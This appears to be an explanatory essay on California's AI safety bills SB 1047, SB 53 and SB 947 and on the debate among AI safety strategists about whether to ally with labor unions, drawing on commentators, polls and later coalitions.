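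SB 7 and SB 947 offer the closest comparison, because Newsom rejected the first and a year later accepted the second, a different version of the same idea. The unions' threat about the presidential race may be one reason. Newsom has not ruled out running in 2028, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and a Democratic candidate would want labor's support.

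But other things had also changed. SB 947 was a new text, and revisions may have answered some of his objections. Newsom was finishing his last session as governor, so he no longer faced years of working with California's employers. He also had a chance to contrast himself with Trump, who had announced a voluntary accord with technology companies the day before, and he told reporters that the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership." All of these favored signing, so the signature alone cannot show which of them mattered. The threat had limits, since Newsom vetoed the nurses' bill and the 45-day notice bill in the same week.

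## What lessons did AI safety strategists draw about working with unions?

After the veto of SB 1047, AI safety strategists disagreed about whether to seek unions as allies. Some argued that only a broader coalition could defeat the technology industry. Others feared that such a coalition would pursue its members' other complaints about AI and neglect catastrophic risk. SB 53 later gave each side some evidence for its view, since unions backed the bill even though it was as narrow as the skeptics had advised.

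### The argument after the veto

Rob Wiblin is a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through quantitative reasoning and supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. He asked on X whether people worried that AI could cause human extinction should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill." Such a bill would combine SB 1047 with rules on disinformation, AI ethics and the concerns of unions and actors.

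The policy analyst Samuel Hammond warned opponents of SB 1047 that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell," in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024). Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, did not want such a bill. He argued that rules on particular uses of AI would burden useful products and do almost nothing about existential risk, because the danger begins when a company creates a sufficiently capable model.

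Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, answered Wiblin the day after the veto in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He conceded that a popular front might succeed, since the public distrusted AI and politicians were eager to regulate it. But he worried about the effect on AI safety advocates, whom he regarded as mostly pro-science and optimistic about technology. He argued that an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation would turn their movement into "just another generic left-wing cause" and lead to paperwork for harmless uses of AI.

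Ball saw the Hollywood campaign for SB 1047 as an early sign of this. He wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI." He suggested breaking the bill into smaller measures, such as audits of frontier models, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and looking for agreement on each.

Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, replied on the blog Astral Codex Ten that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never accept AI safety advocates as allies. Socialists had accused the advocates of exaggerating AI's dangers to promote the companies building it. But the SB 1047 campaign had shown that the advocates were willing to oppose those companies, and two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs, had covered the bill sympathetically. Alexander also thought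 the two sides' worries had converged, as AI safety advocates paid more attention to nearer-term dangers, including inequality.

Alexander concluded, without endorsing a popular front, that advocates should compare the deal Ball's side offered with the one available from the left and take the better one. He acknowledged many cultural and ethical differences with socialists but argued that coalition partners need not agree on everything. He doubted that Ball had much to offer, because supporters had already weakened SB 1047 and the industry had ignored the concessions. In his view, it was up to Ball to show that a slightly weaker bill would win over anyone new.

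That is a sensible test, but Alexander had little evidence about unions. Friendly magazine articles do not show what a union would want in return for its help or how hard it would lobby. As he noted, Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, was himself an effective altruist. SB 1047 is a better example of a working alliance. Alexander said that CalCompute, the public computing cluster, came from the progressive group among the bill's sponsors, and that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those of AI safety groups.

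### Why did the actors support the bill?

Ball and Alexander disagreed less about the actors than they seemed to in their exchange. Alexander thought SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom came from a union that feared AI would copy its members' voices and take their jobs, and that would support almost any bill against AI. He saw more specific concern about existential risk in the later letter from Hollywood artists.

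SAG-AFTRA's letter only partly fits this reading, because it also mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. The union's leaders evidently knew what the bill was for. But a union can take its arguments from a bill's sponsors, so the letter is weak evidence of what the union's members cared about.

The members' statements suggest mixed motives. Mark Ruffalo said AI could aid terrorist attacks, "steal jobs" and create deepfakes, the Daily Dot reported. Adam Conover's dismissal of the "robot uprising" is Ball's best example, although Conover also saw real risks.

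Other supporters contradict Ball's description. Jason George of the union's national board told The Verge, "I'm not afraid of AI," and said he only wanted guardrails. The artists said in their letter that they believed in AI's "dazzling potential." Joseph Gordon-Levitt was a longtime effective altruist, according to Alexander, and is married to Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive when she was on OpenAI's board. The Verge's anonymous contact among the celebrity supporters said many had read the whole bill and had opinions on particular sections, but this person may have wanted to make them look well informed.

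The artists had already won digital replica protections for their own work when they published their letter, so narrow self-interest does not explain why they kept campaigning. They may have been motivated by a general dislike of AI or by distrust of large technology companies. The director Adam McKay urged Newsom to show that he "won't cave to Big Tech," and Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold those companies accountable. Distrust of these companies is closer to the purpose of SB 1047 than Ball allowed, since the bill would have made AI companies answerable for dangerous products.

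A union's motives matter to strategists mainly because they help predict how long it will remain an ally. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 seems to have been sincere, but the union returned to its members' own concerns after the veto.

### Later arguments about a broader movement

Some reviews of the episode were about how to write a better law, not how to build a coalition. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offered four lessons:

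- Both sides should be explicit about the harms they expect and the burdens they would accept.
- Companies should have room to innovate, but the law should set minimum duties of transparency and care.
- Lawmakers should build on developers' existing legal duty to take reasonable care.
- Independent audits and yearly compliance statements deserve another look.

Kohler and Klaus did not discuss unions. They mentioned job displacement once, in a list of more immediate problems that opponents said the bill would not solve.

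Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, considered alliances with workers in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, an early 2025 essay that cites SB 1047 and SAG-AFTRA as a precedent. He predicted that jobs would dominate AI politics once AI agents began to replace workers. Safety advocates could then side with the threatened workers, side with the technology industry, or stay neutral.

Siding with workers could bring advocates popular support, especially for slowing AI development, but would make it harder for them to persuade pro-technology officials in the Trump administration. Siding with the industry would expose them to a public backlash against AI. If they stayed neutral, politicians might see no reason to spend effort on their proposals. Leicht did not choose among the three options.

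He took a firmer position that September in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a general argument that does not discuss SB 1047. He wrote that safety policy has to change with the technology, but that mass movements find it hard to revise their demands. He thought they would probably drift toward more popular causes because they have no visible measure of whether AI risk is falling. He also feared that politicians would dismiss genuine public concern if safety groups appeared to have manufactured it.

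Leicht instead favored separate organizations that each speak for a narrow constituency, on subjects such as work or artists' copyright. Unions fit this model well because nobody can plausibly dismiss them as fronts for AI safety groups.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay in the publication Transformer, makes the opposite case, also without discussing SB 1047. It argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have more power over AI companies than researchers do. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety could not match the industry's power unless it was "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." The essay cites a 2025 poll in which the public ranked existential risk last among its AI concerns. It argues that the issue might therefore need a coalition to reach the agenda at all, in reply to the fear that a broad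 movement would neglect it. The same poll supports Leicht's fear, since coalition partners would have little reason to defend their voters' lowest priority in a negotiation.

Others have made general arguments for broader alliances:

- *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls ideological discomfort "essential for a broad coalition."
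- Sterri and Skjelbred, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, suggest that humanity's most effective path to survival "may run through worker movements." They treat bans on powerful AI, including temporary ones, as a way to buy time for safety research.
- *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) proposes that the field take up workers' interests itself, through support for displaced workers and royalties for artists whose work trains AI models.

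### Jobs, bargains and party politics

Unions may care more about protecting jobs than about making models safe, and the two goals sometimes conflict. Axios reported in *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) that union leaders who wanted action on AI rejected a moratorium on building data centers in June 2026. Building trade unions especially saw data centers as a source of well-paid work. The Iron Workers, a building trade union, backed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but neither bill threatened construction jobs. Their support for modest safety rules is therefore a poor guide to how they would respond to a pause in AI development.

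Even unions hostile to the AI industry often have different complaints from those of AI safety advocates. At an event with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, leaders of several large unions attacked "AI oligarchs" and called for a rollout of AI that put workers in charge, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). A company could satisfy many of their demands and still release a dangerous model. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* expressed doubt that labor, child-safety, data-center and existential-risk campaigners could unite, partly because some of the industry's critics dismiss talk of extinction as hype.

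A second objection is that bargaining with allies can dilute or overload a bill. CalCompute made SB 1047 larger, and Ball cited it as one reason the bill was too sweeping. But there is no sign that sponsors weakened a safety rule to satisfy a union. The documented cuts, including those to SB 53, came in response to objections from companies and other opponents. A true omnibus bill would be riskier, because each added demand could attract new opponents and give negotiators something else to trade away.

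An alliance with labor could also lose votes by making AI safety a partisan cause. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, warns that a left-right split would cause serious trouble but is almost inevitable. The protest group PauseAI US welcomes people with various worries about AI, but its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it must avoid the polarization that happened with climate change.

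Union support did not make SB 1047 a purely partisan bill. Mowshowitz reported that 68 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans supported it in a poll Ball helped word, although few respondents probably knew which unions were involved. Some of the bill's most prominent opponents, including Nancy Pelosi, were Democrats. Partisanship is a greater danger in Congress, where a bill is likely to need Republican votes, than in California, where Democrats control the legislature.

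Later coalitions show that alliances with unions can be either cross-party or partisan. In 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies, according to the website Attack of the Fanboy. Signing a statement of principles requires little commitment, however. The Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising group backed by tech workers and unions, has been much more partisan. One of its leaders said its purpose was to stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector, Blavity reported.

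### Did SB 53 bear out the advice?

SB 53 supports Ball's view that a narrower bill could win over some opponents. It included two of the three measures he had suggested, transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. The third, audits, was dropped shortly before the bill passed. Newsom signed it and even Meta welcomed it, though the expert report behind the bill may have influenced Newsom as much as its narrow scope did.

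The concessions were also much larger than the slight weakening Alexander had in mind, because SB 53 dropped SB 1047's main restrictions on dangerous models. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 "watered-down" while it was still before the legislature. Under Alexander's test, whether Ball's approach was the better deal depends on how much protection those restrictions would have provided.

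SB 53 also shows that advocates could win union support for a narrow bill. Three labor organizations registered support for it, although it did not regulate how employers use AI. The California Assembly committee's analysis placed labor and Anthropic in the same coalition, which suggests that unions were willing to back bills that didn't hurt AI companies. But their registered support does not show that unions would fight hard for a safety bill that offered their members so little.

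The omnibus bill Wiblin described did not become law. Unions instead sponsored separate workplace AI bills, and in 2026 they won several limits on how employers use AI. These limits regulate particular uses of AI, which is the kind of regulation Ball and Mowshowitz had warned about. Unions had their own reasons to seek them and enough influence to get them passed, so AI safety advocates probably could not have prevented them by refusing to join a popular front.
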